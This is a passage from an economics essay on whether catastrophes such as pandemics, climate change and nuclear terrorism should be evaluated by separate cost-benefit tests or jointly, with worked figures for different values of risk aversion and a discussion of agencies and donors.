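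William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's result requires special assumptions about extreme outcomes and about welfare when consumption is near zero. Weitzman (2009) responded the same year in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. A minimum level of consumption makes the WTP finite, but the analyst has to choose that minimum, and the table above suggests that the choice matters a great deal.

### Why the best set is steadier than the WTPs

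With an average climate loss of 22%, society should still avert the mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods, as it should at 20%. The welfare that society ends up with depends only on what it pays and on the danger it leaves in place. In the model, total hardship after carrying out a set of programmes is

[product of (1 + K)] / (R − sum of the a's that remain)

All the leading sets include the climate programme, so the size of the climate threat does not affect how they rank against each other. It affects only how they compare with sets that leave the climate threat in place. The gain from the best set over doing nothing rises from the equivalent of 51% more consumption to 163%.

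The model can rank some policies even when doing nothing would be infinitely bad, a case Martin and Pindyck leave blank on their map. If η is 5 and δ is 2%, any set of programmes that leaves the climate threat in place has an expected welfare of minus infinity. But the model can still rank the sets that remove it, and the best one contains the same four programmes as at η = 4.

In Tsur and Zemel's model, doing nothing can also be infinitely bad, because the total expected harm from repeated catastrophes is infinite above a certain level of pollution. In their example with one mild threat, that level is 30. Doing nothing lets pollution reach 50, whereas the best policy holds it at 10, where welfare is finite.

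This solution requires a programme that removes the extreme threat completely. If β is no higher than η − 1, halving the arrival rate still leaves expected welfare at minus infinity. If expected welfare is minus infinity under every available policy, the planner can't use the model to rank them. The planner then needs a welfare formula that limits how bad life can get, and has to give up the rule that benefits add.

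### What the list leaves out

The list of seven omits some threats, such as nuclear war. If society would avert an omitted threat anyway, the omission doesn't affect the choice among the rest. If the threat will remain, including it lowers R − Σa and raises every B by the same factor. The hurdle is 1 plus a sum of B's, so it rises by a smaller factor and more programmes pass.

At η = 2, adding an unavoidable threat as harmful as the mega-virus would raise the WTP to avert the virus from 15.9% to 18.9%, but the best set of catastrophes to avert would stay the same. Climate would join that set only if the omitted threats added about 0.0064 to Σa, roughly 1.3 times as much as the virus does. The figures used earlier for nuclear war and for AI catastrophes that leave survivors add up to about half the required amount.

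The margin is much smaller at η = 4, where an extra 0.0013 would add storms to the set of catastrophes worth averting. Even ordinary booms and recessions would be enough to add them if growth typically varies by two percentage points from year to year. An omitted risk of extinction has the opposite effect.

### How much do separate tests lose?

A government that tested the seven programmes separately would approve all of them. If η is 2, carrying out all seven is as bad as carrying out the best set and then losing 0.9% of consumption forever, which for the whole world is around $900 billion a year. If η is 4, the loss is 1.9%. If costs add instead of multiplying, the losses are 1.7% and 2.8%.

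Averting the best set of catastrophes is worth 28% more consumption than doing nothing if η is 2, and 51% more if η is 4. Choosing by separate tests achieves about 95% of that gain in both cases.

Using the right method with the wrong η can be worse than using separate tests. The next table gives each policy's loss relative to the best set for that value of η.

| Programmes carried out | Loss if η = 2 | Loss if η = 4 |
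|---|---|---|
| Best set for η = 2 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Best set for η = 4 | 2.6% | 0 |
| All seven | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism, floods, storms | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| None | 22% | 34% |

A planner who can't decide between the two values should look for a set that does well under both. The five programmes in the fourth row are a good compromise, though they aren't the best choice for either value.

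Martin and Pindyck say that simple cost-benefit analysis "fails", and they are right that it can lead to policies that are far from optimal. In their example with WTPs of 60% and 20%, averting both catastrophes instead of one was equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The loss can be larger when there are many threats. With fifty of the earlier small threats, each with a WTP of 2% and a cost of 1.5%, acting on separate tests would leave society 5% worse off at η = 2 than doing nothing.

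The word "fails" is too strong for separate tests of the paper's own seven catastrophes. More than half of the gain comes from the mega-virus programme, which any sensible method would approve, and the programmes that separate tests wrongly accept have benefits nearly equal to their costs. As long as η is at least 1, the loss from separate tests can't exceed the cost of the programmes they wrongly accept.

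Published responses have mostly accepted or extended the 2015 result. *Cost-benefit analysis of averting catastrophes just got a whole lot harder* (2015), an economist's blog post, concludes that it is now much harder to evaluate protection against earthquakes or tsunamis robustly. But in Martin and Pindyck's model, evaluating an earthquake programme takes little extra work once an analyst knows the total B of the other programmes that will go ahead, although estimating the inputs is harder.

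Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments fund every programme against global catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, which is almost the opposite of Martin and Pindyck's advice. They propose a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, this reduction in risk is worth $646 billion to Americans, or 1.6 times the cost. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, it is worth over 20 times the cost. The package would take only about 0.13% of American GDP a year, so testing it separately does little harm. The same rule would be riskier for a long list of programmes that each cost several percent of GDP.

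### One ministry, country or donor

A single ministry or donor rarely spends enough to change how rich a society is, but the ratio of benefit to cost it should require still depends on what everyone else does. Suppose η is 2 and others avert the five catastrophes in the best set. If an agency calculates the benefit of a small earthquake programme as if all seven threats were still present, it should require that benefit to be at least 1.45 times the cost, however small the programme is. If η is 4 and others avert the best set for that value, the required ratio is 4.8.

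The agency can avoid this problem by valuing its programme in the world it expects, with other people's programmes in place. The ordinary test then works, as long as the agency's own programme is small. Since nobody has yet averted any of the seven threats, the right hurdle today is probably much closer to 1. The hurdle will rise as others act, so an old study may overstate what a programme is now worth.

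Agencies that adjust to each other in this way can still settle on the wrong set, such as catastrophes 1 and 2 in the earlier three-catastrophe example, so someone has to compare whole sets.

A donor with a small fixed budget has an easier problem. Every B has the same denominator, so background risk raises the value of reducing each threat in the same proportion and doesn't change how the threats rank. If the threats are independent and would leave survivors, the donor should fund whatever removes the most danger per dollar. The interaction mainly affects how much society should spend in total.

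Countries also err in the other direction because they tend to count only the benefits to their own citizens. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk of global catastrophe by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries sharing the cost should. If benefits are proportional to output, a country with a quarter of the world's output would pay alone only for programmes whose global benefits were at least four times their cost. At η = 2, that is a much bigger distortion than ignoring a hurdle of 1.45.

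### When separate tests are enough

Separate tests are good enough if every programme that passes them also clears its highest possible hurdle. If the programmes that pass are small and together worth 2% of consumption, no hurdle is above about 1.02 when η is 2, or 1.06 when η is 4. Estimates of costs and benefits are rarely accurate enough for such a small difference to matter.

Separate tests also work for large programmes against independent threats if η is 1 and costs multiply. An analyst should compare programmes together in these cases:

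- The programmes that pass are together worth more than a few percent of consumption, and some of them pass only narrowly.
- Two programmes would prevent some of the same events, or one catastrophe could trigger another.
- More than one threat could end humanity.
- Other governments or donors have started large programmes since the analyst estimated the benefits.
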